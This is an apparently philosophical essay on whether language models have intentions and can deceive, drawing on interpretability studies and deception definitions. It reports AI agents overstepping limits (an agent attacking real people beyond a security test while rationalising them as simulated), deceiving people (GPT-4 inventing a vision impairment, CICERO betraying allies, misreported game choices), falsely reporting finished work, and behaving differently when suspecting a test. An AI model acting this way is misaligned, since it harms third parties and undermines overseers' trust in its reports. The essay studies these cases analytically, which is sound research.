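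The researchers could then check whether a wrong move made sense on the model's own map. Someone who looks for her keys in the wrong drawer is still looking for her keys, and a model with an inaccurate map might likewise head for where its map places the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. There are only four possible moves, and on an open floor two of them are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a slightly misplaced map by luck. The figure was highest on grids with few walls, where luck should help most, and fell to 37.4% in full mazes. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than they fitted the recovered map. The fit improved when the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, but that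 also gives each move more chances to fit.

A causalist would want to know whether changing the map changes the moves. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. The evidence that the map affects the moves is weaker than for the Othello network, whose next move changed when researchers altered its representation of a single square. The probes show that GPT-OSS-20B contains information about the goal, but not that it uses the map they recovered to choose its moves.

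The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, against about 0.1% for random guessing. However, routes often run straight for several squares, so guessing "right" five times in a row would probably also beat 0.1%. There is good evidence that the model has settled on its next move, but much weaker evidence that it has a longer plan.

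Predictions of five or more moves worked better before the model reasoned than after, perhaps because reasoning moves the model's resources from the wider layout to the immediate choice. The model may also need to keep less of the route in its activations once it has written the route down.

### How hard a model tries

If intending an end is directing effort at it, one can also ask how much effort a model makes. A poor result doesn't answer this, because the model may have tried hard and lacked the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieved with what they could have achieved by making full use of their abilities. Their score is

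goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result to expect if the model used its relevant abilities fully.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. Given how accurately the model can measure blocks, its towers should average 17 cm, but they average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measured less accurately might only be able to average 16 cm, and would score 1 if it did, even though its towers were shorter.

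The experiments used blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically around 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that repeating a measurement would improve the estimate. To find *R*\*, they first tested each ability separately, for instance by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction.

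Most models did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more. It then built a worse pair of towers than it could have. The researchers found that the longer text of the larger task did not explain the drop in measurements.

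Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others. They also tended to persist in a separate test, where they could either rebuild a collapsed tower of 15 blocks or give up. Encouragement had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

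The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models may make much better use of their abilities. A more lasting limitation, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and stopping its measurements early would serve that aim. A low score would then be the result of a competing goal rather than a lack of effort.

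A low score also doesn't show that a model has no intention of building a tall tower. A tenant who writes her landlord a careless letter still intends to get her boiler repaired. Nor is a high score evidence that a system intends anything in a richer sense, since a working thermostat presumably uses all the ability it has to keep its sensor at 20 degrees. The score is most useful for deciding whether a failure counts against having a goal. For example, if an agent gives up on a restaurant after one refusal, it matters whether it could have thought of asking about cancellations.

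### Writing towards a rhyme

Neither experiment reveals much about how a model gets from an end to the means, but a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reveals more. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word, and traced how some features activate or suppress others.

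Researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This is evidence that the model, although it writes one token at a time, had a rhyme in mind before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only when it got to the end.

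An early sign of "rabbit" might have been just a by-product of reading about carrots, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green". The words in the middle of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. This is much stronger evidence than the probes in the grid-world study provide, because changing the representation changed the model's output in the way one would expect if it was writing towards that word.

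The result also fits Larry Wright's formula quite well, since the model writes "like a starving" at least partly because those words lead to "rabbit". But when the researchers artificially activated the feature for "green", the model wrote towards that word even though it did not rhyme with "grab it". A poet with the wrong word stuck in her head would probably notice and look for another, though the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers were forcing the word on the model. The experiment shows more clearly that the model writes towards a chosen word than that it keeps checking whether the word serves its purpose.

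Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report planning of this kind in models as small as one billion parameters (weights). Anyone who thinks choosing a rhyme in advance is enough for an intention must therefore attribute intentions to these small models.

### How much like an intention?

The philosopher Iwan Williams compared representations like the "rabbit" feature with human intentions in his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* In the abstract, on PhilPeople, he describes the result as mixed. He explains the comparison in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, using five features that philosophers associate with intentions:

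1. Intentions have a *directive function*. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to fit the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there is supposed to make the fridge fit the intention.
2. They vary in how far ahead they look, from clicking one's fingers now to retiring in one's sixties.
3. They vary in how specific they are. A dancer may intend an exact movement, but someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having any particular job in mind.
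4. They involve *commitment*, so they settle what to do.
5. They guide further *planning*.

The last two come largely from Bratman's planning account.

Williams applies these criteria to the "rabbit" feature and to another kind of representation, the *function vector*. A language model given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up" will usually answer "down". Eric Todd and colleagues identified a pattern of activation that encodes the task of finding opposites. When they inserted this pattern while a model was processing the single word "common", with no examples, the model answered "rare". Different patterns encode other tasks, such as translating English into Spanish.

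Both kinds of representation make the model do something, which suggests a directive function. Williams sees two complications. First, on an etiological account of function, a feature that developed during training on text prediction may have the function of predicting rather than directing, though training by reward could change that. Second, the same feature can be active while the model processes a prompt and has no output to direct, so its role may depend on what the model is doing at the time.

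Williams finds good evidence of planning in the rhyme case. A feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for several suitable words, much as an end leads a person to consider means. The chosen word then influences the rest of the line.

Williams finds the least resemblance in commitment. While the "rabbit" feature is active, features for other possible endings such as "habit" are active too, and all of them seem to influence what the model writes. The choice of word is also partly random, so if the model writes the couplet ten times, a few versions may end differently. Williams concludes that these representations bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one, and he suspects that this may be true of current models in general.

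Chance seems the less serious difference. A developer can remove it by having the program always pick the most probable word, but this doesn't make the model any more committed. The rival candidates matter more, because a person who intends to spend her holiday in Denmark is not also half-intending to spend it in Thailand. Even so, once the model has written "like a starving", "habit" no longer makes sense, so the words already written settle the choice. The same could happen on a larger scale in an agent that writes a list of steps and keeps to it, even if its activations contain no commitment to the plan.

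A teleologist can accept Williams's verdict on commitment and keep most of their account. If intending is directing effort at an end, a lack of commitment shows only that the model does not intend things in Bratman's sense. Williams doesn't think this lack rules out every kind of intention either. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, he and several colleagues distinguish three kinds of intention that an artist might need, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative AI models.

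### Why looking inside is not enough

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to replace behavioural tests, and that researchers need to ground these methods in behaviour.

The rhyme experiment supports teleological accounts of intention. Inspecting activations is not enough to show what they represent, and calling the "rabbit" feature part of a plan is justified because suppressing it changes the line. Behaviour alone is not enough either, since it cannot distinguish a model with an imprecise map from one that has stopped heading for the goal. The most convincing evidence comes from changing an internal state that seems to represent an end and finding that the model then adapts its means to the new end.

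### An agent that went beyond its task

Researchers rarely have evidence of that quality about agents that work on long tasks. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

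The agent's conduct looks like a clear case of directing effort at an end, since it found means that nobody had suggested. In one run it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, but it is less clear whether it intended to attack real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

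If the agent really took its targets to be simulated, it resembles Louis, who ran over a man without knowing it was his uncle. It intended an attack, but not an attack on a real person. Its answers to direct questions make this defence doubtful, because they suggest that it could work out that the people were real, and that its reasoning reached whatever conclusion allowed the attack to go ahead. Some agents in *Trilemma* similarly argued themselves out of their doubts about a false claim.

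However, answering a question about a situation and acting in it are different tasks, and a model may use information in one that it does not use in the other. Similarly, a person may agree, if asked, that the shop is closed on Sundays and still set off for it one Sunday morning. One test would be to give the agent conclusive evidence that its targets are real. If it stops, its belief that they were simulated was probably making a difference. If it attacks anyway and finds another excuse, the belief was probably not what allowed the attack. In some cases the model attacked even though it could say that people would be harmed, which suggests the second possibility but does not establish what it represented while it was acting.

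### When a model suspects a test

Tests of this kind assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere, which may not hold if the model suspects it is being tested. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before their release, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

There is evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes affects what it does. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far any awareness of being tested was connected to the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the level at which this awareness shaped a substantive choice, compared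 with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour.

An agent that suspects it is being tested could appear either more or less honest than it is. If it is asked to book a restaurant table and suspects that evaluators are watching, it might refrain from inventing an earlier booking, though it would invent one for a real user. Or it might conclude that the restaurant manager isn't real, and claim an earlier booking that it wouldn't claim to a real person. An experimenter who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't correct for it.

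The problem especially affects tests that change one detail to find out what an agent is aiming at. A note saying that the restaurant checks its call log, or a comments box that nobody reads, is the sort of detail an evaluator would add. If the agent then behaves differently, it may be responding to the detail or to a suspicion that it is being tested. Experiments on deception face the same difficulty. Suspicion may also reduce effort. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse after being told that its answer didn't matter, and a model that takes a task to be artificial might infer that its answer doesn't matter.

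Still, if an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, that is some evidence about its goals. If it invents bookings only when it thinks nobody is checking, its false stories are not a fixed habit and seem to depend on what it expects to happen. A sceptic could answer that it has learned two habits, one for text that looks like a test and one for everything else. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter could introduce signs of checking that the model is unlikely to have met in training, such as a manager who mentions that his sister listens to every recorded call. An agent that understands what this means for its story should become more careful, whereas one with two learned habits should behave as before.

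## Deception with and without an intention to deceive

On the traditional definitions, nobody can lie or deceive without intending to. So anyone who doubts that machines intend things should also doubt that they deceive people, unless the definitions are too strict.

### Lying and deceiving

James Mahon sets out the traditional definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Slightly reworded, they are:

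- To *lie* is to make a statement to another person, believing it to be false and intending that person to believe it.
- To *deceive* is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false.

Lying requires an intention to deceive, but the lie does not have to succeed. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner called Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is somewhere else, but by bad luck the man is there, and the guards catch him. Ibbieta lied without deceiving the guards about where the man was. Deceiving someone does require success, but it can be done without saying anything false. For example, someone with a doctorate in history may truthfully book a restaurant table as "Dr" so that the staff will take her for a wealthy physician, and she deceives them if they do.

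The word "intentionally" in the definition of deceiving rules out accidents. If a woman mentions a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and her friend thinks she means C. S. Lewis, she has misled him but not deceived him. But the word may not rule out enough. Suppose she goes out and leaves a light on for her cat, knowing that the neighbours will think she is at home. On Bratman's view, people can intentionally do things they foresee but don't intend, such as wearing down heirloom shoes by running a marathon in them. Yet it would be odd to accuse her of deceiving the neighbours. It seems that a deceiver must aim at the false belief, at least as a means to something else.

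Some philosophers deny that lying requires any intention to deceive. A guilty witness may say "I did not do it" although he knows that nobody in court will believe him. Roy Sorensen would call this a lie, because he thinks lying is just asserting what one does not believe. On that view, a machine could lie without trying to mislead anyone, provided it can assert things at all.

The traditional definition of lying also requires the speaker to believe that the listener is a person. If an agent suspects it is being tested and concludes that the restaurant manager is a computer program, it is not lying to the manager by this definition, even if its story is false.

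### How much intention?

A behavioural reading of purpose makes the intention condition easy to meet. Some birds drag a wing as if it were broken when a fox comes near the nest. If the fox loses interest, the bird may move closer and try again. This behaviour is plastic and persistent, and it seems directed at making the fox treat the bird as injured. By the same standard, an agent is trying to mislead a manager if it invents a booking and adds details when he doubts it.

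The planning account demands more, because the agent must have settled on misleading someone and let that constrain what it does next. Meta's program CICERO, which plays the alliance-building game *Diplomacy*, may come close. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany they were ready to attack. CICERO can't have made the promise sincerely and changed its mind later, because the agreement with Germany came first. On the planning account, it still matters whether that agreement guided the message to England or CICERO worked out each message afresh.

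Anscombe thought that intending requires a special knowledge of what one is doing and why. If she was right, perhaps no machine has ever intended to deceive. It would at least be very hard to show that one had, since a model can write a fluent explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is correct. And if deceiving requires an intention to deceive, a program could cheat thousands of people out of their savings without deceiving them.

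### A formal definition that keeps intention

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and others proposed a definition that keeps the intention condition but makes it something one can calculate. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it as follows. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
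3. S does not believe φ.

An agent intends an outcome if, roughly, it would accept a different course of action if that outcome were guaranteed. It believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. S is strong with a probability of 90% and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 if T doesn't attack. It also gains 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

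Suppose T attacks only when S retreats. A weak S that retreats gets 1, because T attacks. If it defends, it gets 2, so it does better by pretending to be strong. T still does well to leave a defender alone, because 90% of defenders are strong. All three conditions hold when a weak S defends:

- If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3, so S intends T not to attack.
- T would attack if it saw that S was weak, but acts as though S were strong, so T has a false belief.
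- S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not show a belief that it is strong.

By the same behavioural test, S does not believe that it is weak either, although it has observed that it is. The third condition therefore does not distinguish someone who knows the truth from someone who ignores it. This blurs the difference between a liar and Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who does not care what is true.

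Sahbane and colleagues also trained agents not to deceive. One method removed S's influence on T during training. This produced an honest agent in the war game, but S learned nothing in a second game, where it could gain only by influencing T's bet on a number. Another method checked each strategy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones, which was feasible because the games were tiny. It found the best honest strategy in both games.

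The definition has a gap, because it requires S to aim at T's decision but not at T's false belief. Suppose the restaurant agent asks for a table, and the manager agrees only because he has confused the user with a regular customer. The agent intended the manager to find a table, and it doesn't believe the user is a regular. All three conditions hold, but the agent did nothing to cause the confusion. Requiring S to intend the false belief as well would close this gap.

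### Definitions without intention

Park and colleagues don't require an intention to deceive. On their definition, a system deceives people if it regularly leads them to believe falsehoods, and does so as a way of getting some result other than the truth. In one of their examples, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it were holding the ball. The system had no explicit awareness of the reviewers, but training strengthened the behaviour because it misled them.

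Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, use a functional account, following Vladimir Krstić and research on animals. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal from a sender, and the sender benefits when

1. the receiver responds appropriately to the signal,
2. because the signal means that something is the case,
3. and it is not the case.

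Under one definition, a language model's message is deceptive if it contradicts a truth available in the model's training data or prompt, and if a trusting reader who acted on it would help carry out the model's instructions.

Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* includes two other definitions from 2025. According to Leonard Dung, a system is capable of deception if and only if it can behave in a way that causes false beliefs, or prevents true ones, and does so *because* those false beliefs promote its goals. This resembles Larry Wright's formula, on which behaviour is for the sake of a consequence that explains it. Christian Tarsney instead defines a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener further from what she would believe under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning with all the relevant information and enough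 time to think. This definition does not mention the speaker's mind, so a sincere mistake can be deceptive. Tarsney leaves the mind out on the grounds that a system able to talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

A definition of deception can omit intention but still depend on what the sender believes. Another survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), defines deception by its effects on the receiver but requires the receiver's belief to conflict with the sender's. Under this definition, the receiver's belief may be true, so Ibbieta could count as having deceived his guards.

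### States that a thermostat has

Thormann replaces belief and desire with simpler states, *g-beliefs* and *g-desires* (the "g" stands for "generalised"). A system has a g-belief that *p* and a g-desire that *q* if

1. these states together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true, and
2. with a sufficiently different *p* or a sufficiently different *q*, they would function to cause different behaviour.

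"Function" here means etiological function, so the states must exist because of what they do, through design, training or selection. A thermostat qualifies because it can combine different readings with different settings. With a g-belief that the room is at 17 degrees and a g-desire for 20, it turns the heating on, and a different reading or setting can make it turn the heating off. A table doesn't qualify, because its stable legs let people sit at it, but it can't do anything different if its owner wants them to leave.

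On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if

1. its behaviour causes her to hold a false belief, or keeps her from learning that the belief is false,
2. the system g-believes that the belief is false, and
3. the behaviour results, in the way such states function to cause behaviour, from a g-desire that she hold the belief and a g-belief that the behaviour will make her hold it.

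A thermostat cannot meet these conditions because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone believes. The clause about how the states function also rules out cases like Davidson's climber, whose desire to be rid of the other man unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.

Thormann presents the third condition as a substitute for intention, but some teleologists would call it an account of intention. A system that meets it directs its behaviour at someone's believing something false, using states that exist because they guide behaviour in this way. The system may lack the commitment Bratman requires or the self-knowledge Anscombe requires.

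### A mistake, a flattering answer and an invention

The definitions differ on which of three falsehoods count as deception. In the first, the restaurant agent misreads an old email and sincerely tells the manager that the user has a booking. In the second, a model trained on users' approval agrees with a user that a bridge opened in 1934, although it opened in 1932. In the third, the restaurant agent invents a booking because it has worked out that the manager will believe the claim and make room.

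| Definition | Misread email | Flattering answer | Invented booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | No | Only if the model intends her to go on believing it | Yes, if the agent has beliefs and intentions |
| Formal | No | Only if the model would correct her were her approval guaranteed | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, if it is part of a pattern |
| Taylor and Bergen | Yes | No | Yes |
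| Dung | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thormann | No | Not if it is a fixed habit | Yes |

Surprisingly, some definitions count the misread email as deception. Taylor and Bergen want to exclude accidental falsehoods, but their definition includes this one because the correct information was in the agent's prompt and the error helped it get a table. Dung's condition also holds, because the agent mentions the booking in order to convince the manager of it. Thormann makes the same point with the example of Mary, whose phone shows the wrong day. When a friend mocks her for her mistake, she shows him the phone to stop the mockery, and he comes to believe the wrong day too. Dung's definition only states a minimum for being *capable* of deception, though, and Dung agrees that a system's beliefs matter more if it has any.

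Taylor and Bergen would not count the flattering answer as deception, because a wrong date doesn't help with the user's request for the right one. The answer still misinforms her, so Park and colleagues' definition is more useful for protecting her. But a narrower category could be useful too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that developers can measure flattery by observing a model's behaviour, and can probably train it away. A model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever it detects signs that developers are measuring it.

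The accounts agree about the invented booking, but they would not if training had merely left the agent with a habit of mentioning bookings to reluctant managers. Dung and Tarsney would still count this as deception, but Thormann would not. It would be unclear whether this met the traditional definition, because philosophers disagree about whether a habit that exists to mislead people amounts to an intention to mislead them.

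### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of a language model deceiving someone dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could manipulate people. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, with the help of a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. According to OpenAI's report on the model, GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

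If that reasoning produced the message, GPT-4 had an end, chose a means to it, and considered what the worker would believe. This would satisfy Thormann's definition and come close to the traditional one. Park and colleagues stress that nobody had suggested lying, although an evaluator gave the model hints when it got stuck.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds details that retellings often omit. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and did the browsing for it, because it could not browse. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the hints encouraged the lie.

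Written reasoning also does not always show what produced an answer. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to that answer, but their reasoning included the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Researchers could have tested GPT-4's reasoning by replacing the sentence about making up an excuse with one about telling the truth, then running the model again from there. If GPT-4 had still claimed a vision impairment, the written reasoning would probably not have been guiding it.

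### Choosing A and saying B

A single conversation can't show how often models deceive people or what makes them do it. Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models on games in which two players each choose A or B. The model chose first, then wrote a message to the other player, who had yet to choose. In the main game the players' interests conflicted, so the model could gain by choosing A and saying it had chosen B. The instructions didn't mention deception. The researchers ran each condition 144 times per model and counted how often the message contradicted the choice.

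They then removed the reason to mislead. When all the payoffs were zero, 11 of the 18 models misreported their choices significantly less often. The same number did so when the other player had chosen before the message arrived. Only four misreported less in a cooperative game, in which both players could get the highest payoff together. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained significant in four models. Reminding the models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misreporting in eight.

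The most informative result for a teleological account comes from changing the order of play. A message can't influence a choice that someone has already made, so if a model misreports less often when the choice comes first, it seems to have been misreporting to influence the choice. The comments box that nobody reads would test the restaurant agent in the same way.

The highest rate of misreporting in the competitive game was about 50%. A rational player might aim for 50%, because an opponent could read a player who always lied as easily as one who never did. But a model that picked its message at random would also contradict its choice half the time. Models misreported less when they had nothing to gain, which counts against mere carelessness.

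Taylor and Bergen do not claim that the models intended anything, and compare the behaviour to that of birds that feign injury. The models may also have learned from their training data how people bluff in such games. Many of the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. However, setting the payoffs to zero tended to have a larger effect on models that did better on a test of causal reasoning, with a correlation of 0.57. If that relationship holds, newer models may be more selective about when they mislead.

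### Why clear cases are hard to establish

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

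Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in AI research, including striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and words that assume an intention. In one study, a model acting as a company's assistant wrote positive comments about the company on request. When an auditor later asked whether it had received any unethical requests, it did not mention this one. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classified the request as unethical. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a deceiver must keep an accurate representation of the truth while misleading someone, and that researchers who cannot show this should be careful about using mental terms.

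Smith and colleagues want to build a detector for strategic deception, and to test it they need examples that are definitely deceptive. But some candidates may be learned reflexes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines in the same way at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it probably isn't trying to change what the owner believes.

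Other examples look more like fiction. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a guard hiding a security breach from the President. It denied the breach, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described the guard's expression. It was probably not trying to fool anyone. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini it was Qwen, another company's model, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The researchers think it may have been sincere.

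Even a deliberate falsehood may not be an attempt to deceive. A user told the model Gemma 3 that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him make a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Because this explanation gave him a reason to reject the answer, Gemma was probably not trying to make him believe it.

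Agents may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. If the restaurant agent tells the manager that the user booked last week, and tells the user that it had to invent a booking, it is hard to blame a misread email for the false claim.

### Intent in law

Fraud usually requires that someone knew a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant another person to rely on it. If machines can't intend anything, a victim has to find a person or company that did. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts need not settle whether machines have minds, because legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, and American law recognises contracts that software forms without human review. In an experiment, Gervais and Nay asked an agent to set up a web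 server while they introduced repeated faults, and in 50 trials it never switched goals. They note that courts treat such persistence as evidence of purpose, although honest and dishonest agents can be equally persistent. They would hold the people behind a system responsible rather than make the system a legal person. That works well for a contract, since whoever deploys a booking agent means it to make bookings. Fraud is harder. If the agent invents a booking, the user may have asked only for a table, and the developer may have trained the agent to be honest. A court might then have to ask whether either of them knew that the agent invented bookings and used it anyway.

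## Bullshit and indifference to truth

A lack of concern for truth can count towards fraud. Harry Frankfurt thought it was also typical of *bullshit*, a kind of speech he distinguished from lying. If he was right, a machine that never tries to deceive anyone about the facts might still be a bullshitter.

### What a bullshitter hides

Frankfurt's example in *On Bullshit* (1986) is a Fourth of July speaker who says that the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, created a new beginning for mankind. The speaker wants the audience to think he is a patriot, not to convince them of this claim, and it makes no difference to him whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it.

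Frankfurt, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, says that a bullshitter might not deceive us about the facts or his beliefs, but must be trying to deceive us about "his enterprise". A speaker might, for example, appear to be describing history when he is really advertising himself. So on Frankfurt's account, bullshit involves both indifference to truth and an attempt to mislead people about what one is up to.

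In *Bullshit activities*, Easwaran (2023) restates the idea in terms of intentions. A speaker is honest if she believes what she says and mainly aims to get someone else to believe it by trusting her. She is lying if she has the same aim but believes what she says is false. Otherwise she is bullshitting. She may be aiming at something else, like the captured American soldier in John Searle's example, who recites a line of German poetry to his Italian captors, hoping to pass for a German officer. Or she may want people to believe her but have no view on whether what she says is true.

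On both accounts, whether a remark is bullshit depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve with it. The restaurant agent that invents an earlier booking is not bullshitting in Easwaran's sense if it knows the story is false and needs the manager to believe it. The agent that falsely reported clearing a Gmail inbox is a better candidate for bullshitting, if it wrote the report only because such tasks usually end with one.

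### The case for soft bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in "ChatGPT is bullshit" that people should stop calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". Someone who hallucinates has senses that normally represent the world but have gone wrong. They later wrote in the Scientific American article "AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes" that ChatGPT, by contrast, "never tries to represent the world".

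For Hicks and his co-authors, an utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. It is *hard bullshit* if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and *soft bullshit* otherwise. They added the soft kind because some of Frankfurt's examples don't seem to involve a hidden agenda. When Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal was ill, she told him that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she wasn't trying to deceive him about that.

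They then argue that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter, roughly as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, it intends to produce convincing text, because that is what its designers built it to do. So it still doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. A speaker that doesn't intend to convey truths is indifferent to whether what it says is true.
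5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it says.

Lacking an intention to convey truths isn't enough to make something a bullshitter, since a rock lacks that intention too. Hicks and his co-authors answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech, and that its designers made it to do so convincingly.

Step 4 is false as it stands, because a liar doesn't intend to convey truths but isn't indifferent to them. The argument requires the stronger claim that ChatGPT has no interest in either conveying or hiding the truth. That claim is easy to accept if ChatGPT has no intentions. But if it has intentions, aiming to be convincing doesn't rule out aiming to be accurate. A job applicant who wants to impress an expert has to get her facts right, so she intends to do so as a means of impressing him.

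Hicks and his co-authors reply that true sentences are often likely, so a bullshitter can be right fairly often without caring about truth. This describes a system that repeats what people most often write well enough, but it is less convincing for a system that correctly answers a question most people get wrong.

### Does imitating a speaker mislead anyone?

More tentatively, they argue that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit:

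1. ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech.
2. It acquired this function through design and through training that resembles artificial selection. Functions of this kind are directed at results much as intentions are.
3. So there is a sense in which ChatGPT intends to imitate human speech.
4. To imitate human speech is to try to pass for a speaker with beliefs and intentions.
5. So ChatGPT intends to mislead people about its agenda.

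They also appeal to Dennett's intentional stance, saying that we predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we suppose it wants to convey the truth, and better if we suppose it wants to seem like a normal conversational partner. They allow that it intends this in a sense that is "perhaps not literal".

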